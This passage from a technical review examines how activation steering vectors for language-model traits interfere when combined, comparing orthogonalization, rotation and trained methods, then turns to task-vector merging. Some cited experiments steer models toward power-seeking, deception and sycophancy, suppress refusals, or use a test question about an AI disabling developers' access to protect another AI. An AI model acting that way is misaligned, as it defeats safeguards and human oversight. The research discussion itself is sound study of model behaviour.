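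A vector that works alone may also work only within a narrow range of strengths. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward seeking power. The model's power-seeking score peaked when they added about half the extracted vector and fell when they added more. Their vector for coordinating with other AI systems has a cosine of 0.87 with the power vector. If the two vectors are equally long and we add half of each, the total push along the power direction is 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 0.94 of the full power vector, well past the peak. The power-seeking score could therefore fall even though both vectors push toward power.

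Single vectors also need to be tested for side effects, because a trait score measures only the intended behavior. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived a steering vector from fine-tuning on insecure code. The vector led Qwen3.5-27B to give harmful answers in all 16 request categories they tested.

A fair test of composition applies each vector alone, on the same prompts and at the same strength as in the sum. Suppose a style scores 76 at full strength, 50 at half strength and 48 in a tuned mean with another vector. Of the 28-point drop, 26 points come from halving the strength and only 2 from adding the other vector. Subbiah and colleagues compare the pairs with single vectors at full tuned strength, so the losses they report can't be divided this way.

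### Unequal lengths and overlapping directions

Steering vectors that each work alone can distort the mix of traits when added together. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the vectors for several traits and tones in Llama-3.2-3B in *ORBIT*, which proposes rotating activations instead of adding vectors. The longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but the ratio was 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21, and different traits had the longest vector at different depths. Among the tones at layer 14, the cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic".

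To see what these numbers do to a sum, let u have length 1, let v have length r, and let c be the cosine between them. The sum u + v pushes the activation

- by 1 + r·c along the direction of u
- by r + c along the direction of v

Without any overlap, these pushes would be 1 and r.

| Length of v (r) | Cosine (c) | Push along u | Push along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
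| 1 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 | −0.45 | −0.26 | 2.35 |

When two steering vectors have equal lengths, a cosine of −0.45 between them removes almost half of each vector's push. A cosine of 0.46 strengthens each push by almost half, which can take a trait beyond the range where steering works. If u is much shorter than the other vector and the two don't overlap, u keeps its full push but makes up little of the combined edit. If a researcher then scales down the sum to keep the text coherent, u may become too weak to have a noticeable effect.

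In the last row, adding u and v pushes the activation *away* from u's trait. This happens whenever r·c is below −1, so at a cosine of −0.45 it takes a length ratio of only about 2.2. (The row combines a length ratio from the traits at layer 7 with a cosine from the tones at layer 14, so it doesn't describe a measured pair.)

Scaling the vectors to equal length removes the imbalance in the table, but the behavior may still be unbalanced. A vector's length is the distance between two average activations, and some traits may need a larger shift than others to show in the text. With the *unit norm* method at layer 20 of Qwen, for example, one style in each pair scored 63 on average and the other scored 50.

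Increasing the strength can compensate for a negative overlap, but it makes the edit longer. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, a combined edit that pushes by 1 along each direction has length √(2/(1 + c)). This is 1.41 when the vectors are orthogonal, 1.91 when c is −0.45 and 1.17 when c is 0.46. Conflicting traits therefore need a larger edit for the same effect, and larger edits damage the text more.

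Choosing a different layer changes the overlaps between steering vectors but doesn't reliably remove them. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the vectors for the same two tones could range from near zero to strongly negative across a model's layers.

They also tested plain sums, setting the strength for each combination as high as coherence allowed. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering toward a single tone improved that tone in 95% of cases. With two tones, 49% of the targeted tones improved, and with three, 35%. Multiplying these percentages by the number of tones gives 0.95, 0.98 and 1.05, so steering improved about one tone per answer whether it targeted one, two or three. Across three models and two sets of attributes, the number of attributes improved per answer was between about 0.6 and 1.2 in five of the six settings. The exception was the trait set in Llama-3.1-8B,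 where a sum of three vectors improved about 1.7 traits per answer.

Part of this decline may come from the scoring. Without steering, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 3.8 out of 10 when the judging model rated one tone at a time and 5.1 when it rated two, which left less room for improvement with two tones. The averages should have been about the same, because each of the five tones appears equally often in both sets of tests.

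Strength doesn't explain every failure. Ghasemi and colleagues added the vectors for each pair of five traits (deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy) in Qwen-2.5-7B and varied the strength of the sum. The average trait score was 2.13 out of 10 with no steering, 2.15 at a quarter of the reference strength and 2.16 at half. At full strength, it fell to 2.02, and coherence dropped from about 90 to 46 out of 100. In the main experiment, single vectors had raised the average score from 1.29 to 2.89, so these vectors worked alone but failed in pairs at every strength tested.

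### Why do extracted vectors overlap?

Vectors for related traits can overlap. Ghasemi and colleagues compared 13 trait vectors and found mostly small cosines, but the vectors for deception and dishonesty had a cosine of 0.76. Honesty and dishonesty had a cosine of only about −0.52, even though they are opposites. One likely reason is that each vector also reflects the particular examples used to compute it.

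Those examples often show more than one trait. In one question from the data that Ogasawara and colleagues used for coordination, developers plan to limit another AI's capabilities because it is too powerful, and the model must say whether it would disable their access to protect that AI. A "yes" shows coordination but also a willingness to take control from people, which may help explain the coordination vector's cosine of 0.87 with the power vector. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that, similarly, some examples written to show either warmth or sycophancy show both.

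The instructions for the tone vectors suggest the same explanation. Ghasemi and colleagues made the "expert" examples by asking for advanced terminology and research citations, and the "concise" ones by asking for minimal words and no elaboration. Answers that follow the expert instructions will probably be long, so a negative cosine between the two vectors isn't surprising. The examples would need to include short expert answers for the vectors to separate length from expertise.

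Extraction can also pick up content unrelated to either trait. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduced such content deliberately. The researchers built vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for each concept. They used one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics.

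The vectors from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic. They scored 0.306 for steering on a scale from 0 to 2, while vectors from the balanced set scored 0.565. When Xenos and colleagues removed the known topic direction from the skewed vectors, the score rose to 0.583, so the planted topic appears to have caused the drop. Their own method keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. It uses no topic labels, yet it reduced the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543.

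Xenos and colleagues steered with one vector at a time, but the same kind of contamination would do more harm when vectors are added. Suppose two unit vectors for unrelated traits each have a cosine of 0.849 with the same topic direction. Even if their remaining components are orthogonal to each other, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.849², or 0.72. Their sum moves the activation by 1.70 along the topic direction and by only 0.53 along each vector's remaining component, so the largest part of the edit is an unintended shift toward the topic.

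The cosine between two steering vectors doesn't by itself identify the cause of their overlap. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for six personality traits in several small models. In preliminary results, the sycophancy vector aligned most strongly with extraversion and had little or no correlation with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. Extraverted text may be more flattering, or the examples of both traits may just share a chatty style.

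More varied examples can reduce overlap that comes from a shared topic or style, but they won't make deception independent of dishonesty. Researchers can also avoid adding vectors by extracting a single vector from examples that show the whole combination, as *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does. Comparing that vector with the separate ones shows how much of the combination the separate vectors account for.

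### Do nearly orthogonal vectors add better?

The best evidence that adding steering vectors can work comes from Kang and colleagues, whose vectors had pairwise cosines close to zero. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each trait, they first searched four layers and five strengths for a combination at which the vector worked on its own. Language vectors worked best in early layers and had almost no effect in the latest layer tested, while vectors for conciseness and for suppressing refusal worked best in somewhat later layers.

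When Kang and colleagues applied a language vector and a refusal-suppressing vector at these layers, the combination scored higher on average than written instructions in all four models. Their score is the harmonic mean of success on each trait and the relevance of the answer, so failing on one trait lowers it sharply. With the conciseness vector added, the combination still beat written instructions in every model, though results varied more between languages. Conciseness and refusal suppression had the same best layer, so the three-vector test summed those two vectors directly at that layer.

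Steering for language and conciseness together did worse than written instructions on average. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a slight overlap between the two vectors. They find the overlap in later layers, and it may partly reflect how many tokens each language needs. But they added the vectors in earlier layers, for example at layers 6 and 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The written instructions also make the two pairs hard to compare. Models often refuse harmful requests even when told to comply, so a combination that suppresses refusal can beat the instructions easily. Asking a model for a short answer in German usually works, so the instructions are much harder to beat for language and conciseness. The difference between the pairs may therefore reflect how well prompting works in each case more than the angles between the vectors.

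Ogasawara and colleagues make a more direct comparison, because they measured the same trait alongside several others. They scored wealth-seeking by how strongly Llama 2 7B Chat preferred the wealth-seeking answer to the alternative. They then varied the strength of a second vector from −2 to 2 and calculated the standard deviation of the score.

| Second vector | Cosine with wealth vector | Standard deviation of wealth score |
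|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Myopia | 0.028 | 0.57 |

The disturbance shrinks only a little as the cosine falls. If it were proportional to the cosine, and the vectors were equally long, the myopia vector would disturb the wealth score only 4% as much as the power vector does. It actually disturbs the score 74% as much. Some of this disturbance may be damage that any vector of that size would cause.

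The wealth and myopia vectors also interact, even though they are nearly orthogonal (their cosine is 0.028). With the myopia vector at −1, changing the wealth vector's strength from −1 to +1 moved the wealth score over a range of 1.93. With the myopia vector at +1, the range was 1.20, or 38% smaller. If the myopia vector only added a fixed amount to the wealth score, the two ranges would be equal.

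## Does making steering vectors orthogonal repair the interference?

Orthogonalizing steering vectors removes their overlap at the layer where they are added. This helped somewhat in the published tests, but much of the improvement came from accompanying changes, especially limits on how far an edit can move an activation. Orthogonalization also can't fully undo a side effect that comes from content two traits share.

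### Subtracting the overlap

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, the standard method, keeps one vector and subtracts from the next one whatever lies along it. For unit vectors u and v with cosine c, v becomes

v' = v − c·u

which is orthogonal to u and has length √(1 − c²). Any further vector loses its components along all the vectors before it.

Ogasawara and colleagues' power and coordination vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Making the coordination vector orthogonal to the power vector leaves it with only 49% of its length. Scaling it back to full length roughly doubles everything left in it, including any sampling error.

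The order of the vectors decides which trait benefits. Suppose we want to raise power-seeking and lower coordination by the same amount, using vectors of length 1:

| Edit | Push along power | Push along coordination | Length of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference, u − v | +0.13 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| Gram–Schmidt, power first | +1 | +0.38 | 1.41 |
| Gram–Schmidt, coordination first | −0.38 | −1 | 1.41 |
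| Symmetric orthogonalization | +0.36 | −0.36 | 1.41 |
| Exact solution | +1 | −1 | 3.92 |

Gram–Schmidt protects only the first trait from the other trait's edit. When power comes first, the power vector still raises coordination by 0.87 and the trimmed coordination vector lowers it by only 0.49, so coordination rises when it should fall. A symmetric version, which changes both vectors equally, moves both traits in the right direction but weakly. The exact solution needs an edit almost three times as long as the orthogonalized ones, and long edits damage the text.

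Gram–Schmidt can also remove part of the trait itself. The vectors for deception and dishonesty that Ghasemi and colleagues extracted have a cosine of 0.76. Suppose this is because both contain a common part s, while deception also has a part a of its own and dishonesty a part b. Subtracting the overlap from the dishonesty vector then gives

v' = 0.24s + b − 0.76a

About 57% of the squared length of v' is specific to dishonesty, 10% is common to dishonesty and deception, and the remaining 33% points opposite to what is specific to deception. Adding v' to make a model more dishonest therefore also makes it less deceptive in some respects.

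If the shared part is an artifact, such as a topic that happens to dominate both sets of examples, it makes more sense to remove it from both vectors. Xenos and colleagues did this with a topic they had planted, and their steering score nearly doubled. But they already knew which direction to remove, whereas the overlap between two trait vectors doesn't show how much of it is an artifact.

### Warm without being sycophantic

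A model that acts as a therapist should be warm without agreeing with everything the patient says, so Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warmer and less sycophantic at the same time. Each score below is the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the answer showing the trait. The "predicted" row is the unsteered score plus the two edits' separate effects.

| | Warmth | Sycophancy |
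|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.5 | 85.0 |
| Sycophancy reduced | 26.5 | 46.0 |
| Warmth raised | 66.0 | 84.5 |
| Both, predicted | 31.0 | 45.5 |
| Both, plain addition | 30.0 | 51.5 |
| Interaction | −1.0 | +6.0 |
| Both, orthogonalized, by adding | 42.0 | 51.5 |
| Both, orthogonalized, by setting a level | 43.0 | 51.5 |

Reducing sycophancy costs 35 points of warmth, and the warmth vector adds only 4.5. These separate effects predict a warmth score of 31.0, and the model with both edits scores 30.0. Nearly all the damage is therefore a side effect of the sycophancy edit. The interaction of −1 is too small to matter. (Every score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests 200 test questions, so one point is two questions.)

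The interaction is larger for sycophancy. The other edit reduces sycophancy by 39 points, but adding the warmth vector, which barely changes sycophancy on its own, reverses 5.5 of those points.

The sycophancy edit moves warmth by 35 points, while the warmth edit moves sycophancy by half a point. The difference can't come from the cosine between the two vectors, which is the same in both directions. One reason may be that the warmth vector is weak, given how little it changes warmth itself.

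Compared with plain addition, the orthogonalized edits leave sycophancy at the same level and raise warmth by 12 or 13 points, so some of the warmth loss was avoidable. Warmth is still at least 18.5 points below the unsteered model's. The comparison has no scores for each orthogonalized edit on its own, so we can't tell whether their individual side effects were smaller or whether they interacted in a helpful way.

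The remaining loss may come from content that the two traits share. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to keep sycophancy out of their warmth examples. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 write 1,000 sets of answers. Each set covered five levels of warmth, with the same facts and the same amount of agreement at every level. In 503 of these sets the answers were supposed to contradict the user, and GPT-6 Astra checked them and found none that endorsed the user's belief. But the sycophancy examples came from an older data set, and its sycophantic answers may well be warmer than its other answers. Even after orthogonalization, hardly any training examples fell in the warm, non-sycophantic region where the combined edit is meant to take the model.

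### A change of coordinates

The method that Ogasawara and colleagues propose differs from Gram–Schmidt. They write an activation as

x = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …

where the u's are the steering vectors and r is orthogonal to all of them. Each trait now has its own coordinate, and the steering vectors are the axes of the new space, where they count as orthogonal. A researcher changes the coordinates and then converts the result back into an ordinary activation.

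Converting back to the original coordinates restores the overlap. If we add δ to z₁, the activation becomes x + δu₁, just as in ordinary steering, so changing coordinates doesn't affect additive steering at equal strengths. Yet in the warmth test, the orthogonalized edits scored 12 points higher than plain ones even when both were additive, so they must have used different strengths or different vectors. The paper's appendix on warmth describes orthogonalization as removing the projection of one vector onto the other. This procedure, Gram–Schmidt, does change the vectors and may have produced the gain.

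The coordinates do matter if we *set* z₁ to a target level t₁ instead of adding to it:

x' = x + (t₁ − z₁)u₁

The activation still moves along u₁, but the distance now depends on where it started. An activation already at the target does not move. This prevents the overshooting that made the power-seeking score fall at high strengths.

We can also set a trait's level without changing coordinates, by using the dot product u₁·x in place of z₁, but then the order matters again. For example, if u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), we might start from x = 0 and aim for a level of +1 on u and −1 on v. If we set u first, setting v afterwards lowers the level of u from 1 to 0.04. If we set v first, setting u afterwards raises the level of v from −1 to −0.04. The new coordinates give u − v = (0.4, −0.8) in either order.

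The dot products with u and v are then 0.4 and −0.4, not 1 and −1. The coordinates reach their targets exactly, but only because each is measured with a probe vector orthogonal to the *other* steering vectors, as in the "cat" and "happy" example. The method therefore fully separates two traits only if later layers read them with the same probes, which the construction does not guarantee.

Ogasawara and colleagues compared setting levels with and without the change of coordinates, so their results help show where the gain comes from. "Disturbance" is the standard deviation of one trait's score as the strength of another varies. "Range" is how far a trait's score can move while a second trait stays fixed.

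| Llama 2 7B Chat | Plain addition | Setting levels by dot product | Setting levels in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance, trait pairs with cosines of 0.62–0.87 | 1.51 | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set second | 0.83 |
| Disturbance of wealth by myopia, cosine 0.028 | 0.57 | 0.23 if set first, 0.21 if set second | 0.22 |
| Range, overlapping pairs, second trait at −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
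| Range, overlapping pairs, second trait at +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |

Most of the gain appears once the edits set levels instead of adding. The wealth and myopia vectors have almost no overlap to remove, yet the disturbance falls by 61%, compared with 45% for the overlapping pairs. For the overlapping pairs, the change of coordinates gives both traits the same disturbance, 0.83. Without it, the average disturbance across the two positions is lower, at 0.67, but one trait gets most of the protection.

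A test with three traits at once points the same way. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers steered toward truthfulness, less toxicity and less bias together, and measured accuracy on a benchmark for each:

| | Bias (BBQ) | Toxicity (Toxigen) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Plain addition, full vectors | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Plain addition, limited strengths | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
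| Setting levels by dot product | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Setting levels in new coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Limiting each vector to the range where it works alone undoes much of the damage from plain addition. Setting levels raises the scores well above those of the unsteered model, and then changing the coordinates lowers all three scores slightly.

Other tests are less favorable to the method. On Qwen3 8B, the average range over six combinations was 0.58 with plain addition and 0.54 with levels set in the new coordinates. The new method did better when the second trait was at −1, but that advantage came from one of the six combinations.

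When GPT-5-mini rated the model's free text, rather than the model choosing between two answers, setting levels in the new coordinates gave a range only 15–18% larger than plain addition did. Setting levels by dot product had almost no effect, with a range of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The change of coordinates therefore seems to be necessary in free text, which is the opposite of what the multiple-choice scores suggest. It isn't clear why setting levels by dot product would work so well on answer choices but barely change the text.

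### Rotating the activation

Another way to prevent overshooting is to turn the activation without making it longer. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, do this for one trait at a time. They choose a plane with perpendicular axes b₁, the trait's direction, and b₂, which captures how that direction varies between layers. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, steering to the angle θ gives

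h' = h − p + |p|·(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂)

The rotation changes only the part of h that lies in the plane and keeps the length of h the same. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point toward the trait. Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation after every normalization step that precedes an attention or MLP block.

A full rotation took models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

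A rotation also overwrites anything else in the plane. On Qwen2.5-3B, scores on general benchmarks dropped at rotation angles between about 160° and 280°. Without the adaptive rule, both 3B models wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, while the 7B to 14B models stayed coherent. Vu and Nguyen suspect that small models have more features mixed into the same plane.

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, extends this idea to several traits with a single rotation:

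1. For each trait, take the usual difference vector, scaled to length 1, and a second axis for the main way in which individual examples vary around it.
2. Find perpendicular axes for the space that all these vectors span together.
3. At each token, take the dot product of the activation with each trait vector. If it is positive, the trait gets a weight of 0. If it is negative, the weight is its size.
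4. Add up the trait vectors with these weights and scale the sum to length 1. This is the target direction.
5. Replace the activation's component in the shared space with one of the same length that points along the target.

An optional "boost" then adds a push toward each trait that has a positive weight. The trait vectors keep their original angles to each other, despite the word "orthogonal" in ORBIT's full name, because only the axes of the shared space are perpendicular. If two traits have equal weights and a cosine of −0.45 between them, the target has a cosine of 0.52 with each, compared with 0.71 if they were orthogonal. ORBIT does remove the imbalance between long and short vectors, and the rotation itself adds no length. It also doesn't steer tokens that already express all the traits.

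The table gives average scores out of 10 from GPT-4o-Mini for the targeted attributes. The tones and traits are the same as in the tests of plain sums.

| Model and attributes | Two: none / sum / ORBIT | Three: none / sum / ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 5.06 / 5.72 / 5.94 | 5.22 / 5.49 / 5.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 5.07 / 6.00 / 6.44 | 5.21 / 5.62 / 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 4.98 / 5.67 / 6.09 | 5.16 / 5.74 / 5.65 |
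| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 1.76 / 2.50 / 4.03 | 1.92 / 2.33 / 3.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 1.66 / 1.69 / 3.44 | 1.79 / 1.84 / 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 1.69 / 2.27 / 3.36 | 1.86 / 2.21 / 3.83 |

ORBIT was clearly better than summing the vectors for traits. For tones the advantage was small, and with three tones it disappeared in two of the three models. In most settings, coherence was similar for both methods or slightly higher with ORBIT. On six general benchmarks, accuracy mostly stayed within three percentage points of the unsteered model's.

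Most of the gain seems to come from the boost, which is a selective form of vector addition. Across all pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with the rotation alone and 3.51 with the standard boost. The rotation accounts for about a fifth of the improvement, and it lowered coherence from 93 to 86. Applying edits at every layer, and only to tokens that need them, may matter more than the rotation.

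Ghasemi and colleagues also tried combining separate rotations for each trait. When they applied the rotations one after the other, the result depended on the order, as it does with Gram–Schmidt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best of these combinations raised empathy from 6.75 to 7.56 and left sycophancy at about 2, while ORBIT reached 8.75 for empathy and 3.44 for sycophancy. This comparison isolates the effect of using a shared space only if the boost was off.

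A better way of combining two directions helps little when they really oppose each other. The shared space helped much less with "concise" and "expert", whose vectors have a cosine of −0.45. The average score was 6.63 without steering, 6.91 with the best combination of separate rotations and 7.03 with ORBIT.

### Too long or too similar?

In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) tries to separate failures caused by edits that make activations too long from failures caused by edits that overlap. Deng extracted vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism from single pairs of prompts and added all three at 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B. At a total strength of 0.3, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 15 to about 80,000.

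At a steering strength of 0.5, the residual stream grew to 3.4 times its usual length. After normalization, the original content would reach the next block at about 30% of its usual magnitude, even if the edits had not otherwise disturbed it.

The three vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87. The final activation had a cosine of about 0.65 with each vector when Deng added it alone, and about 0.4 when Deng added all three. Deng argues that the overlap made the vectors weaken one another, but vectors with positive cosines should reinforce each other. The sum of three unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.81 has a cosine of 0.93 with each, compared with 0.58 if they are orthogonal. The drop to 0.4 therefore needs another explanation, such as how later layers respond to activations so far from normal.

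GEMS applies Gram–Schmidt to the vectors at each layer and token, after also removing their overlap with the current output of the attention block. It then mixes them into that output without changing its length:

output = |H|·(w₀·h + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃), with w₀² + w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1

Here H is the attention output, h is its direction and the e's are the orthogonalized vectors. With Deng's weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, the output turns by at most about 9 degrees at any layer. The edits are strongest at layer 14 and weaken toward both ends of the range of layers.

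Deng then tested whether the model could still do arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, which have nothing to do with the three traits:

| Set-up | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 46 (92%) |
| GEMS | 49 (98%) |
| GEMS without orthogonalization | 46 (92%) |
| GEMS at equal strength in all 12 layers | 48 (96%) |
| GEMS applied to the whole layer's output | 2 (4%) |
| Plain addition | 2 (4%) |

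Overlap between the vectors didn't cause the collapse, since the model does as well without orthogonalization as it does unsteered. The three extra problems that GEMS solved are too few to show an improvement. Excess length is therefore the most likely cause, but no run removes only the limit on length. Plain addition also removes orthogonalization and the fading across layers. It differs in scaling too, because it multiplies vectors of length 1 by fixed strengths, while GEMS scales them to the attention output. The plain edits may therefore have been larger to begin with.

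Keeping the length constant isn't enough either. The model still fails when GEMS is applied to the whole layer's output, even though this preserves length and orthogonality. Deng attributes the failure to disturbed factual knowledge in the MLP blocks. A simpler explanation is that the edit is much bigger. Rotating the layer's output by up to 9 degrees changes everything the residual stream has accumulated, while rotating the attention output by the same amount changes only one contribution to the stream.

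Orthogonalization did affect how the traits were expressed. Without it, the text stayed grammatical but drifted into philosophical jargon, and the edit's projection onto the empathy direction, which came first, was 1.82 times as large at layer 22. All three vectors have a component along the empathy direction, and adding these components using the cosines from layer 14 predicts the same ratio.

Whether to remove the common part depends on what it represents. The three prompts that defined the traits were all abstract, rather grand statements about failure and trust, while the prompt they were compared with was an ordinary business memo. Much of the overlap could come from that difference in style, in which case removing it loses little. After Gram–Schmidt, only about 28% of the minimalism vector's squared length remains, and GEMS nearly doubles the remaining vector to restore its original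 length. If the common part was essential to minimalism, the result would be a strong edit for something else.

### Training vectors to stay apart

All the methods so far start from vectors that someone has already extracted. MAT-STEER, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced, learns the vectors together:

f(a) = a + G₁(a)·v₁ + G₂(a)·v₂ + …

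Each G is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation a. The training loss has four parts. The main one makes the whole distribution of edited activations from bad examples resemble that of activations from good examples, not just their averages. Two penalties keep the gates near zero on good examples and mostly closed on bad ones. The last penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between the vectors. After each edit, MAT-STEER scales the activation back to its original length.

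Gram–Schmidt removes part of a vector whether or not the trait depends on it. Training with a penalty on cosines can instead search for a different vector that still produces the trait, and can leave some overlap if no such vector exists. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a handful of vectors can easily be orthogonal in thousands of dimensions. However, this doesn't guarantee that the orthogonal vectors will produce the intended traits.

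On prompts from HelpSteer, a data set of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, GPT-4 preferred MAT-STEER's answers to those of nine other methods in 56% to 74% of comparisons. The unsteered model wasn't among the nine. Ghasemi and colleagues included it when they trained MAT-STEER on the same data set to make Llama 3 8B more helpful, coherent and concise. MAT-STEER lowered helpfulness from 3.47 to 3.23 on a scale from 0 to 4 and made the answers longer, while ORBIT kept helpfulness at 3.47 and made them shorter. For pairs of traits in Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-STEER scored 1.51, barely above the unsteered model's 1.42, and ORBIT scored 3.08.

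K-Steering, a method by Oozeer and colleagues, avoids fixed vectors. It trains a small neural network to classify attributes from activations, then changes each activation in the direction that most increases the classifier's scores for the chosen attributes. Because it recomputes this direction for every token, it can follow curved boundaries that a single vector would miss. It doesn't need orthogonal directions, but it assumes that whatever helps the classifier recognize an attribute will also make the language model express it.

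In the tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, K-Steering barely changed most attributes. With a single tone in Qwen-2.5-7B, its average score was 4.10, the same as without steering. Its poor results with two or three tones in that model are therefore weak evidence about composition. Unlike the methods based on extracted vectors, both trained methods also need new training whenever someone adds an attribute.

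### Small models and model judges

Each of these methods looks best in its own developers' tests, all of which used fairly small models. The largest model with numerical scores for combined traits had about 8 billion parameters. Deng also tried GEMS on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but evaluated the results only by reading samples of their output. Vu and Nguyen found more interference in 3B models than in larger ones, so both the interference and the benefit of repairing it could be smaller in the models people use most.

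Most of the scores for written text also come from other language models. Ghasemi and colleagues checked theirs by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate all the trait answers from Qwen-2.5-7B again. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with those of GPT-4o-Mini, and both judges ranked ORBIT above the plain sum for two and three traits. With one trait, where the methods scored about the same, the judges ranked them differently. The large differences for traits are therefore probably real, but the differences between methods for tones, at a tenth of a point, are too small to rely on.

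## Why do task vectors add as well as they do?

Task vectors have combined much better than steering vectors. In the best-known test, one image model with eight task vectors added to its weights kept about 91% of the accuracy of eight specialist models. How well task vectors combine depends more directly on how much each one changes the model's outputs on the *other* tasks' inputs than on the angles between them. Pre-training appears to keep those changes small. The vectors in the test were also nearly orthogonal, but their angles don't explain the result.

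### Eight image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues started from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eight tasks. The tasks were recognizing car models (Cars), textures (DTD), scenes (SUN397), traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of satellite images (EuroSAT and RESISC45). They summed the eight resulting task vectors, multiplied the sum by a single coefficient, and added it to the original weights.

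Normalized accuracy is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the specialist's, which accounts for some tasks being harder than others. Sums of two task vectors averaged 98.9% on this measure, and the best sum of all eight reached 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on all eight data sets together. For text, merged pairs of T5 language models that other people had fine-tuned for jobs such as summarization and sentiment analysis averaged 96.7%, though results varied more from pair to pair.

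Merging works better in larger CLIP models. Later papers that repeat the eight-task test report normalized accuracies of 76.5% to 78.0% for the small ViT-B/32 and 88.8% to 89.3% for the large ViT-L/14. The 91.2% figure is therefore probably for ViT-L/14, and comparing it with ViT-B/32 results would be misleading.

The cosine similarities between the task vectors were close to zero, except for tasks that resemble each other, such as the two satellite tasks or the three that involve reading digits. Ilharco and colleagues "speculate" that near-orthogonality limits interference, but they didn't test the idea.

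The angles between task vectors can't fully explain how well they add, because scaling the vectors changes the merged model's accuracy but not the angles. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, added the eight task vectors to ViT-B/32 at full strength, and average accuracy fell to 19.9%, far below the 47.3% of the model without fine-tuning. With a tuned coefficient, average accuracy was 70.4%.

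Length explains part of the difference. The sum of eight orthogonal vectors of equal length is 2.83 times as long as one of them. Ilharco and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.3 to 0.5 often worked best, and multiplying the sum by 0.3 makes it 0.85 times as long as a single task vector. The combined edit then contains only 30% of each task vector, which is apparently enough to keep most of the benefit.

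### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, describe what successful merging requires. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x. The model has *weight disentanglement* if, for every input x that belongs to task t,

f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ0 + α_t·τ_t)

and if inputs that belong to none of the tasks get the same output as before fine-tuning. The α's are the coefficients, and the equation has to hold over some range of them. In other words, only the digit vector may affect what the model does with digits.

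The definition doesn't mention angles. It also doesn't require the specialists to be accurate, or the outputs to change in proportion to the coefficients.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from this ideal with the *disentanglement error*. For two tasks, they measure how often the model with both vectors predicts a different label from the model with only one task's vector on that task's inputs, then add the two rates. The error includes both side effects and interactions. If adding the satellite vector to the digit specialist changes its predictions on 10% of digits, that adds 0.1 to the error, whether the satellite vector would change those predictions by itself or only together with the digit vector.

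In ViT-B/32, the error was small near the pre-trained weights and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. This helps explain why coefficients below 1 work best.

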